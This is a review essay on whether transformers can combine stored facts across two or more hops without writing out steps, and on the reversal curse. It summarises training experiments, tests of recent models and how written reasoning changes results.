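Transformers can learn to answer two-hop questions directly if their training text also combines the relevant facts. Facts that appear only separately are harder to combine, but in one small experiment an ordinary transformer learned to do so after researchers changed only its training text.

### Two-hop sentences about invented people

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, by Yannis Karmim, Luis Martí and colleagues (2026), compares nine ways of adding text to pretraining. The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with the six attributes that Allen-Zhu and Li had used, such as a birth date and an employer. They split the people into two groups of 50,000 and gave each person one friend and one enemy from the same group.

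The basic training text contained ordinary biographies of everyone. The researchers then added two-hop statements about only one of the groups, the exposed group. These came in English or as database-style records, and either left out the bridge entity or named it:

| | Bridge entity left out | Bridge entity named |
|---|---|---|
| English | Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. | Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford. |
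| Record | Marcus Halloway / friend.birthcity / Ashford | Marcus Halloway / friend / Delia Crane / birthcity / Ashford |

A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters was pretrained, then finetuned on questions about three quarters of the exposed group. It was tested on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group.

| Text added to pretraining | Exposed group, two-hop | Unexposed group, single facts | Unexposed group, two-hop |
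|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Single facts as records | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| English, bridge left out | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| English, bridge named | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Records, bridge left out | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Records, bridge named | 2% | 37% | 2% |
| All four two-hop forms | 76% | 82% | 1% |

Training only on statements that named the bridge entity did not help models combine facts, probably because a model can predict "Ashford" from the name "Delia Crane" alone, which takes only one fact. Leaving her name out makes the training text resemble the test questions.

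No format helped with the unexposed group. Some formats also made the model worse at recalling single facts about them, probably because biographies made up only 30% of the text in each training batch. But forgetting doesn't explain the two-hop failure, because a Llama-style network trained on records without the bridge entity recalled 99% of single facts about the unexposed group and had a two-hop accuracy of 1%. When the GPT-2-style model recalled both facts about someone in this group, it never combined them correctly, a compositionality gap of 100%.

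More training of the same kind would probably not have helped either, since the model had already received about 16 times as much as a standard rule recommends for its size. Larger models with 354 and 774 million parameters also scored 1% on the unexposed group. But Karmim and colleagues pretrained these larger models only on biographies, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger model could learn from two-hop text about some people to combine facts about others.

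Even the 76% for the exposed group may not reflect much combining of facts. The researchers kept the test questions out of finetuning, but they don't describe keeping the corresponding statements out of pretraining. A model that has read "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can answer from memory. Also, when the model knew both single facts, it answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 76% overall. If it had been combining facts, knowing both should have raised its accuracy. The researchers suspect that the added text taught the model associations about particular people rather than a general method.

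### How much data longer chains need

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a general skill, because the training text did not contain the answers to the test questions. The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch on text about 500 invented people in five tiers of 100. Each person had 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", to people in the next tier. The training text included every individual fact and a random sample of multi-hop questions with their answers, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The researchers then tested the models on other questions with the same number of hops. They repeated the experiment with 250 people and 10 relations.

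The table shows the smallest number of training questions that gave an accuracy above 80%, and what share of all possible questions that was.

| Hops | Smaller world | Share | Larger world | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 80% | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 40% | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 16% | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The researchers tried only one number of two-hop training questions, so fewer might have been enough. They conclude that the data required grows exponentially with the number of hops, although three chain lengths are few to base a trend on. The number of possible questions grows even faster, so the share needed for training falls. In the larger world, a model trained on an eighth of the four-hop questions could answer nearly all the others.

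The growth comes mainly from the number of ways to combine relations. With 20 relations, there are 20² = 400 possible two-hop questions about one person and 20⁴ = 160,000 four-hop questions. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 examples were enough to teach the model to answer four-hop questions.

Training the model on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones, cut the number of four-hop examples it needed from 2 million to 100,000, though it also required 132,000 easier questions. Mixing the same easier questions with the four-hop ones from the start helped only a little. Larger models did not need less data, at least up to 770 million parameters in the smaller world, and neither did a GPT-2 model already trained on ordinary text.

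Longer chains also require more layers. In the smaller world, a two-layer network answered 31% of two-hop questions correctly and a three-layer one 96%, while four-hop questions took five layers to reach 95%. Yao and colleagues prove that, for some sets of relations, a transformer that answers k-hop questions must have at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where p is the number of bits per value, d the width of the network and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the pattern of attention doesn't depend on which person the question is about. For the GPT-2 model in these experiments, with a width of 768, 12 heads and, say, 16-bit numbers, the bound is k divided by about 1.2 million. It shows that no fixed network can handle chains of unlimited length, but it doesn't explain why four hops took five layers.

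Learning two-hop questions does not automatically prepare a model for longer ones. Karmim and colleagues' models scored 1–2% on three-hop questions in every format, even for the exposed group.

### Putting single facts where a second hop would stand

Yao and colleagues' training data included nearly all of the tested facts in other combinations. Venuto and Venuto tried to help a model combine facts that were absent from all training combinations, by changing how the training text presented single facts. They trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer on a small version of Wang and colleagues' invented world, with 200 entities and 20 relations. As in the original, 5% of the facts were unexposed.

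Their idea follows from the finding that ordinary training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look those facts up. They presented every fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front. This moves the fact to the position that the second hop occupies in a two-hop question:

| Training example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact, usual format | Bob | employer | | Acme |
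| Two-hop question | Alice | husband | employer | Acme |
| Single fact, new format | placeholder | Bob | employer | Acme |

When the network answers the two-hop question, it computes at position 2 that Alice's husband is Bob. In the new format, Bob's name already appears at that position. The example still contains only one fact and doesn't mention Alice.

With this addition, accuracy on two-hop questions made up entirely of unexposed facts rose from near zero to 100%. The improvement came late in training, as in the earlier grokking experiments. In a version of the world with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy also rose but had not reached 100% when training stopped. Venuto and Venuto expect it would have with more time, but they lacked the resources to check.

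They then removed parts of the recipe one at a time:

- **New format for unexposed facts only.** The model failed to combine unexposed facts. Putting a fact in the right position is therefore not enough.
- **New format for all exposed facts but only some unexposed ones.** The model combined some of the unexposed facts in the small world and none in the large one.
- **No two-hop examples.** The model could not combine any facts, exposed or unexposed.

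Venuto and Venuto suggest that the exposed facts act as a link. These facts appear in training both in two-hop questions and in the new format, so the model can learn to process the two formats in the same way. It can then process unexposed facts in the new format that way too. This explanation fits the first and third tests well. It fits the large world in the second test less well, because the model should have been able to combine at least the unexposed facts that appeared in the new format during training. The researchers suggest that the sparser world or too little training may be responsible. They inferred the explanation from accuracy scores and did not trace what happens inside the model.

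Still, the main result is strong evidence against a fixed limit, at least in this small world. When the researchers changed only the training text, an ordinary transformer combined facts it had never been trained to combine.

### Identity statements for two-hop questions

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, by Pengxiao Lin, Zheng-An Chen and Zhi-Qin John Xu (2025), describes a method that uses no two-hop examples. The researchers trained models on single facts and on statements that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Bob → Bob".

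The identity statements address the same problem that hampered some looped networks, which is that a model represents a name differently as output than as input. To test for this mismatch, the researchers copied the model's internal state after "Alice, husband" into the place of "Bob" in "Bob, employer". A model trained without identity statements could not then produce "Acme".

In the easiest task, with one possible relation for each hop, identity statements raised two-hop accuracy to almost 100% in models with the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma architectures. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations increased to nine.

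This decline suggests that the model learns a shortcut. As with husbands and wives, training favours weights that reuse a pattern, and here this creates a direct link from Alice to Acme. The link is enough if Alice has only one possible answer. If nine relations lead from her to nine different answers, a model that relies on the link cannot tell which is correct, and guessing would give an accuracy of 1/9. Lin, Chen and Xu wrote in the first version of their paper, *Identity Bridge*, that their method "resolves" the compositionality gap. In the revised version, they call the solution in their one-layer model "clearly a form of shortcut pattern".

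GPT-2 scored higher than the shortcut allows when it started training with unusually small weights. Its internal state after "Alice, husband" also moved closer to its state for "Bob", as one would expect if it was actually identifying him. Stronger weight decay had a similar effect on the internal states.

Lin, Chen and Xu also found signs of direct links in pretrained models. They finetuned these models on single facts and then tested prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of" (omitting "author"). For questions that a model had learned to answer correctly, finetuning also made the right city more probable after these prompts. Pretrained models can already repeat a name on request, so they may have learned something like an identity statement from ordinary text.

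*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, identity statements are necessary for two-hop reasoning. Without them, the model's representation of an entity as an answer stays almost unrelated to its representation of that entity as the start of a new fact. Identity statements can't be necessary in general, because Venuto and Venuto's model succeeded without them.

Venuto and Venuto also tried identity statements in their own world, again without two-hop examples, and accuracy was zero for both exposed and unexposed facts. Their world has 20 relations at each hop, so each entity has 400 two-hop questions, and the answers must include a large part of the 200 entities. A direct link from an entity to its possible answers would do very little to identify the right one. The test adapted the original method, and it did not establish whether identity statements would help a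 model that is also trained on two-hop examples.

### Is exposure to multi-hop text necessary?

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if that person appeared in multi-hop text during pretraining. Venuto and Venuto's result contradicts this conclusion as a general rule, but the two experiments are compatible.

Karmim and colleagues tested nine formats for the text about the exposed group but always presented the unexposed group in the same ordinary biographies. Their experiment shows that practice with the exposed group doesn't carry over to people whose facts appear only in such biographies. It didn't test other ways of presenting the single facts about the unexposed group, which is what Venuto and Venuto changed.

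The form matters because, as Ye and colleagues found, a model can use a fact as the second hop only after it has been trained on the fact in that role. The more often the fact had appeared in that role, the sooner their model learned to use it there. Multi-hop text puts facts in that role. Venuto and Venuto's format does too, without a first hop, and Zhang and colleagues' retraining of the upper layers had a similar effect. A model therefore seems to need training on each fact in a form that the second lookup can use, and multi-hop text is only one way to provide it.

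Karmim and colleagues also set a harder test, in which nobody in the unexposed group had ever been a bridge entity in the training text. In Venuto and Venuto's world, each entity had 20 facts, and on average only about one of them was unexposed, so nearly every entity had served as a bridge through its other facts. Venuto and Venuto's format might not work for entities that have never served as a bridge.

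### From invented worlds to ordinary text

The new format relies on every question having the same layout. In ordinary writing, Bob's employer can come up anywhere in a sentence, so a program would have no single position to move the fact to. The format may also depend on GPT-2 numbering positions from the start of the text. With rotary encoding, which most models now use, attention depends on the distance between tokens instead. Adding a placeholder at the beginning doesn't change the distance between "Bob" and "employer", so it may have less effect on these models.

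Ordinary text may also make such devices less necessary, because it often mentions related facts close together. Karmim and colleagues acknowledge that this could substitute for explicit two-hop statements, but they could not test the idea with their invented biographies. The largest network in any of these training experiments had 774 million parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

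The training objective also differs from that of real language models. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that Wang and colleagues, whose set-up Venuto and Venuto adopted, trained their models to predict only the answer. A normal language model also has to predict what follows "Alice's husband's", which could be any of Bob's relations, and it learns which of them happen to follow in its training text.

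Zhang and Chen tested whether this matters using Fu and colleagues' harder test, in which only one of two groups of entities appears in two-hop sentences. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never answered more than 1.2% of the questions about the other group correctly, whichever way they trained it, and doubling the number of two-hop sentences did not help. They then built a looped network that passes its prediction of the bridge entity to the second round as if the name were part of the text. When trained only on answers, the best-suited version reached 99% on the other group and stayed there. When trained on every token, it peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%, although it could still recall both facts.

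The decline occurred in the second hop, and its cause is unknown. No one has run a comparable test on Venuto and Venuto's format. Yao and colleagues did train their models on every token, and the models still scored almost perfectly, but on facts they had already been trained to combine.

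## Do larger and newer models still have these failures?

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 combine facts without writing out the steps far more often than GPT-4 did, but they still fail often, especially on longer chains. It is unknown whether they have also become better at reversing facts. The progress fits the simplest explanation of the compositionality gap, that earlier models were too small or had too little training, but doesn't prove it, because developers changed much more than size and training time between models.

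### Two-hop questions about numbers

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a test of latent reasoning on real facts that models already knew. One of the questions is which chemical element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Most of the questions start with a fact that gives a number, such as someone's age at death or how many seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. The next hop is from that number to an element, the state that was that number in order of joining the Union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus that number. Longer chains add further hops, such as to the state's motto or the winner's year of birth.

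Greenblatt chose the questions so that guessing and memory would help little. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score below 5%. The facts in a question have little to do with each other, so few training texts would mention Tesla's age at death together with the matching element. Greenblatt also tried to avoid phrases like "the 17th US president". That phrase appears next to "Andrew Johnson" so often in training texts that models may treat it as another name for him. Greenblatt had to rely on judgment for these choices because the developers of the leading models don't publish their training texts.

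Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly. It also answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning, so the questions were fair. The table shows how three other models did when they had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

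Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4. The percentages are shares of all questions, so some wrong answers may come from missing facts. Missing facts can explain few of Opus 4.5's errors, because it knew nearly all of the facts and still combined them less than 31% of the time, a compositionality gap of about 70% or more. If Gemini 3 Pro knew the facts equally well, its gap was about 40%, a large improvement for questions of this kind. For comparison, GPT-4o got only 5.7% of the year questions in SOCRATES right, which also had a number as the bridge entity.

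On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. If Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 60% of the time at each link between two facts, it would answer 36% of three-hop questions and 22% of four-hop ones. Its actual three-hop score is close to 36%, but its four-hop score is far below 22%. This calculation is rough because the longer questions also use other types of facts, but it suggests a limit on how many lookups the model can do in a row.

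The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with filler tokens, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Filler contains no information about the answer, but the network processes every token, so it can do more calculation before it answers. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler.

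Greenblatt didn't investigate why filler helps. Filler adds positions in the text but no layers, so it can't help when the second fact is stored only in layers that the computation has already passed. For the questions that the model got right only with filler, the second fact must have been stored somewhere usable, and the model must have failed without filler for some other reason.

Gemini's scores are less certain because Google offers no setting to turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of each answer, put 20 solved examples in the prompt to discourage reasoning, and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. Gemini might still have reasoned in text that the access service didn't pass on. Greenblatt estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that this seriously inflated the scores. Raising the 20-token limit on answers made little difference, and Gemini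 failed on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easy.

### Leo Gao's prediction

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that future language models would still have trouble combining facts without a reasoning trace. Gao turned this prediction into two questions on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. The first was whether, by 2026, a model could directly give the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The second, harder question was whether it could name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

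Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered the easier question correctly in all 128 of Greenblatt's attempts. Gemini answered the harder one correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. Both questions had been public for three years, so a model might have seen the answers. Greenblatt therefore also wrote 300 new questions of each type.

| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
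|---|---|---|
| What is the sum of two facts? | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Which element has that sum as its atomic number? | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.5 can easily find an element from its atomic number as a separate question, but adding this step after a sum cut its accuracy from 85.7% to 7.3%. The network can look up both facts for the sum at the same time, but it can't begin to look up the element until it has the sum. Wang and colleagues had found the same difference with invented facts in their small transformers, which could use unexposed facts in a comparison but not in a two-hop question.

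Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both bets should pay out. That is hard to dispute for the easier question, since Opus 4.5 needed neither solved examples nor repetition. It is less clear for the harder question, because Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 always failed and Gemini usually needed filler. Gemini's prompt in the main runs also included solved examples, which the rules probably did not allow, although Greenblatt reports that simpler prompts reproduced its success. The general prediction that models would struggle still held for most of them in January 2026, at least when one lookup depended on another.

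### GPT-6 Astra

No one seems to have published a rerun of Greenblatt's questions on models released later in 2026. The nearest thing is Rohan Subramani's informal test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Without writing out any steps, Astra could reportedly solve maths problems that take people about 30 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that take two or three minutes. Subramani suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems, and so wrote 24 new prompts.

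Four of the prompts are versions of one question, asking for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one Belgrade's airport is named after. Each harder version replaces a name with a description, so the model has to find Belgrade from the Danube, the Danube from Ulm, and finally Ulm from Albert Einstein.

| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
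|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is a well-known fact, but having to recall it first reduced Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. Accuracy seems to depend on the length of the chain as well as on how obscure the facts are. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can handle two or three.

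The test is small and has no error bars, but the difference is too large and consistent to be luck. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Subramani collected 540 answers from each model, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any of them. However, a model may have answered some questions correctly without going through every step. Most surnames have four to ten letters, so a guess at the element will sometimes be right, which may account for part of Sol's 30%.

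Subramani also noted that one of Gao's bets was still open, with a market probability of 68% for "yes". He did not recall compelling evidence that any model before Astra could do what the bet required. Greenblatt's 128 correct answers out of 128 are such evidence for the easier question. Astra can't settle either bet because it came out after the deadline.

Astra's design may partly explain its success. Fortune (2026) describes a report by the technology publication The Information that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a form of looping. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited the use of this technique. Looping allowed Zhang and colleagues' small networks to combine unexposed facts. Subramani suggests that it helps Astra in the same way, by giving it several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is simply more intelligent, which Subramani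 finds unsatisfying because it lacks a mechanism.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, sees less of a difference between looping a model's layers and adding new ones, because both add hidden computation before the next token. He is right that both add computation, but looping still helped when Kohli and colleagues compared networks that did the same amount. Nobody outside OpenAI can make that comparison for Astra.

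### Two hops with the facts in the prompt

*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* reports a much less encouraging result. For this work, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who had earlier worked on the 100,000 invented biographies, trained 64 models from scratch. The results were public by December 2025, and the manuscript followed in November 2026. The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on one or two trillion tokens of high-quality web text. Some were transformers, and others were linear models, which keep a memory of fixed size instead of attending to every earlier token.

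The two-hop test puts all the facts in the prompt. For example, the prompt might say that Ann was born in 1987, Ben in 1962 and Cleo in 2004. Three more sentences each say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, such as "Dora was born in the same year as Ben." The model then has to give Dora's year of birth. The prompt is about 100 tokens long, and choosing one of the three years at random would score 33.3%.

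Every model stayed within 5 percentage points of that figure except the transformers with 8 billion parameters, which scored about 50%. A model would get that score if it followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed the rest of the time, or if it had only learned to rule out one of the three years. Most of the advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the sentences. Other attributes, such as cities or colleges, and other wordings of the question gave similar results.

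The models could find facts in a prompt. All of them scored at least 99% when the prompt listed five people's birth years and asked for one. They also weren't weak for their size. One of the 8-billion-parameter transformers matched Llama 3.1 8B on a set of standard benchmarks after about a fifteenth as much training.

Unlike Greenblatt's test, this one gives the model the facts in the prompt. The model doesn't need to have stored them in the right layers, so the leading explanation of the compositionality gap can't account for this failure. The models seem to lack the more basic skill of using the result of one search as the starting point for another.

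Some other models can combine facts given in a prompt. Llama 3 8B, which has the same number of parameters as Allen-Zhu's models, could combine some facts when Balesni and colleagues tested it. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of possible answers for each hop, so the model needed no stored knowledge. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining, whereas the Llama and Opus models had also been finetuned, and Llama had been trained on far more text. Eight billion parameters can therefore be enough, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the amount or the kind of training made the difference.

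Allen-Zhu suspects that these failures come from the kind of training models receive, and recommends mixing examples of reasoning into pretraining early on. Many developers save most of these examples for later, when the model has already learned most of what it knows and training has to change the internal states it has formed. If the examples come early, those states can adapt to reasoning while the model is learning facts. In earlier work from the same series, a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions could not learn to correct errors through brief finetuning. It needed about as much further training as the original pretraining.

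None of the 64 runs tested this advice, because they all used the same web text. The evidence for it comes from much smaller experiments, where a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters became nearly perfect at a synthetic multi-hop task because its training included examples throughout. That network also had extra connections between neighbouring tokens, but adding the same connections to the 8-billion-parameter transformer did not make it reliable. If the result carries over to ordinary text, the right examples help more than an eightyfold increase in size.

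### Reversal in current models

I know of no test of how the leading models of 2025 and 2026 handle facts seen in only one order, though one may exist. Repeating the experiment by Berglund and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was given a celebrity's parent and named the child for 33% of the pairs, would not answer the question. Hundreds of discussions of that experiment now state that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, so a new model can learn the fact in the same order as the question, from parent to child.

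Testing models on less famous families has a similar problem, because a larger collection of web text is more likely to contain a rare fact in both orders. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, transformers trained on both orders scored nearly the same in both directions, even for relations that don't read the same both ways. A new model could therefore answer every question about real parents and children and still be unable to reverse a fact that appeared in only one order in its training data.

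A proper test needs facts the model hasn't seen, so researchers have to finetune it on invented people or insert them into its pretraining data. Outsiders can do this with open models but have limited access to the strongest closed ones. The problem still appears in the most recent evidence, which comes from small open models. In experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues from April 2026, models succeeded only if training made them produce the name that the reverse question asks for. The 2023 experiments found no improvement between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, so there is little reason to expect that size alone has since removed the curse.

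### More scale or different data?

The rise from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro shows that models can now combine facts more reliably than in 2023. The cause of the improvement is unclear because OpenAI and Google have not published these models' sizes or training data, and they may also design and finetune their networks differently.

Even within one company, a larger model is usually trained on more text, including more sentences that leave out a bridge entity and more facts in the position of a second hop. Developers may also have added multi-hop questions or written solutions to the training set, which would give the model practice at this task. If these new kinds of examples raise accuracy, the gain will look like an effect of scale on a graph of accuracy against size. A developer could also make the reverse mistake and credit a new data mixture for a gain that the same model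 would have got from longer training.

Measures of general progress have the same weakness. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), unwritten reasoning improves as a pretrained model gets better at predicting text, and some architecture changes improve it further. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of this link from published results. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and it falls with more parameters, more text or better text. A correlation with perplexity can therefore show that better pretraining helps, but not which part of it helps.

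To separate these causes, researchers have to train models of several sizes on the same known text. Allen-Zhu did this for facts in the prompt, and increasing the transformers from 3 to 8 billion parameters raised their scores from chance to about 50%. This effect of size is real but fragile. For stored facts, Karmim and colleagues found no gain between 124 and 774 million parameters. Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and a single run with 8 billion parameters cost Allen-Zhu's employer, Meta, about $100,000.

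## What do written reasoning steps change?

Written reasoning helps with two-hop questions because it splits them into lookups the model can already do. A reversed fact can't be split this way, so the model has to guess answers and check each one in the direction it learned. This takes much more text and works only if the right answer is among the guesses.

### Two lookups in a row

Take the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" A model that writes out its steps does two separate lookups:

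| Text so far ends with | Lookup | Model writes |
|---|---|---|
| The performer of "Imagine" is | From song to performer | John Lennon |
| John Lennon's spouse is | From person to spouse | Yoko Ono |

When the model writes Lennon's name, the name enters the first layer in the same form as any other input. The model can then use all its layers for the second lookup, so it doesn't matter how deep in the network the fact is stored or whether output and input representations match. This is why the models that Balesni and colleagues tested did well on new two-hop questions with a reasoning trace but only at chance without one, and why a trace avoids the intransitivity that Zhu and colleagues proved.

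Ofir Press and colleagues, who named the compositionality gap, also proposed self-ask prompting to narrow it. The prompt contains a few solved examples. In each, the solver decides whether the question needs follow-up questions, such as "Who is the performer of 'Imagine'?", then writes and answers them one at a time until it can give the final answer. The model imitates this pattern on a new question. In an ordinary reasoning trace, the model may skip a step or state it vaguely, but self-ask makes it write each lookup as a plain one-hop question. A program can also pass the follow-up questions to a search engine, but a correct answer then no longer shows that the model knew the facts.

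*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) looked for this effect inside models by measuring the activity of neurons linked to particular facts. These neurons were less active when a fact was part of a two-hop question than when it was asked about directly. Step-by-step reasoning increased their activity, but not equally in all models.

### Searching for a name backwards

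"Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" is a one-hop question, so self-ask has nothing to split. If the model writes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", it still needs the lookup it never learned. But it can list actors and recall each one's mother until it reaches Mary Lee Pfeiffer, because each step goes from child to mother, the direction it learned in training. One user reported in 2023 that GPT-4 usually found Tom Cruise after a prompt suggested listing famous celebrities and their mothers. That prompt revealed that the son was famous, which the original question doesn't.

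The experiment by Berglund and colleagues included 1,000 celebrities. Writing a line such as "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" for each of them would take about 10,000 tokens, at roughly ten tokens per line. If the right name is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the model will need about 5,000 tokens on average to reach it. The "Imagine" question needs only one extra sentence. A model that starts with the most famous actors will find Tom Cruise quickly, but that doesn't help when both parent and child are obscure.

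Even with a complete list, GPT-4 would miss about a fifth of the matches, because it could name only 79% of these celebrities' parents. A long list can also produce false matches. If a model wrongly names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as the mother of one celebrity in a thousand, a search through 1,000 names has a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong match.

Searching through all 100,000 invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies would take about a million tokens. The model would probably start repeating names or leaving some out long before it finished, since nothing in the question steers it towards the right one. Minor celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents' are also hard to find by listing, because they rarely come to the top of a list and the parent's surname gives no clue. A commenter in the forum discussion *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse* compares the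 problem to cryptographic functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The method also works only if the model can list the possible answers. Suppose a model has learned "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" and is asked what Hawthorne composed. It would have to list pieces of music and recall the composer of each, but there is no obvious place to start, and a description can be worded in countless ways.

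In the multiple-choice tests by Lin and colleagues, models could check a supplied list of answers, but only for facts they had learned with the name first. Accuracy remained higher for those facts even when the models wrote down a relevant fact before choosing, so the written step didn't make up for having learned a fact in the wrong direction for the check.

### Reasoning models and reversed questions

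Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested how much reasoning helps leading models answer reversed questions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models about each in both directions. A direct question asks for the item that comes later in the article, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. For example, the article on the band Love and Money names the band before its bassist, Bobby Paterson, so the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

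The researchers first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the beginning of the article, up to the word it had to supply, and having it answer without reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The table shows how often GPT-5 could recall the stored facts without the article.

| | Direct question | Reverse question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
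| Answering at once | 82.9% | 74% | 9 points |
| With reasoning | about 95% | about 93% | 2 points |

When they answered without reasoning first, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Reasoning added 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which nearly closed the gap.

This is the best evidence that reasoning helps current models with reversed facts, but it doesn't test facts that appear in only one order in a model's training data. The researchers defined the direction by a single article, and other web pages may well introduce Paterson before the band. The reverse questions also contain extra details, such as the three former members of Friends Again, so that only one answer fits, and those details shorten the list of candidates.

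Calderon and colleagues also found that models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, or better, when they could choose from four answers. They conclude that models store the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. However, as with Lin and colleagues' similar claim, one-way lookups would be enough to explain the result.

### Listing, remembering or just more computation

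Reasoning may improve answers in ways other than listing and checking. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied why reasoning helps with factual questions that mostly need only one lookup. In their reasoning traces, the models seldom made step-by-step deductions. They tended to list candidate answers, mention related facts or plan web searches, even though they had no web access.

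In one experiment, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original trace. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered. The original reasoning raised accuracy more, to about 28% and 57%. When the model gives only one answer, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from extra computation rather than from the content of the trace. Some of GPT-5's 19-point gain on reverse questions may have the same cause.

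The content of the reasoning steps also matters. Gemini gave a wrong name when it was asked for the tenth king of Nepal and answered immediately. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got to Birendra. The researchers then gave the model the list without the answer and turned reasoning off, and it still answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The list works because it lets the model approach the answer in a familiar order, much as GPT-4 found Bible verses by their numbers.

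A trace can also lead a model to a wrong answer if it contains invented facts, and a model that searches through 1,000 celebrities has 1,000 chances to invent one. When every fact in a trace was correct, the final answer was right 41% of the time on the first set of questions and 71% on the second. When at least one fact was invented, those figures were 26% and 32%. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between traces for the same question.

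### Stored facts that a single pass cannot reach

If a model gets a two-hop question wrong when it answers at once, but right after writing both steps without a search engine, it almost certainly had both facts in its weights and failed to use them the first time. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't otherwise recall, but at most 20% of the facts that hadn't passed the test for storage. Adding more facts to the training data would do little to help models recall the facts they had already stored.

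For reversed facts, a successful search shows only that the model has stored "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and can produce Tom Cruise's name. It doesn't show that the model has any association that leads from her name to his.

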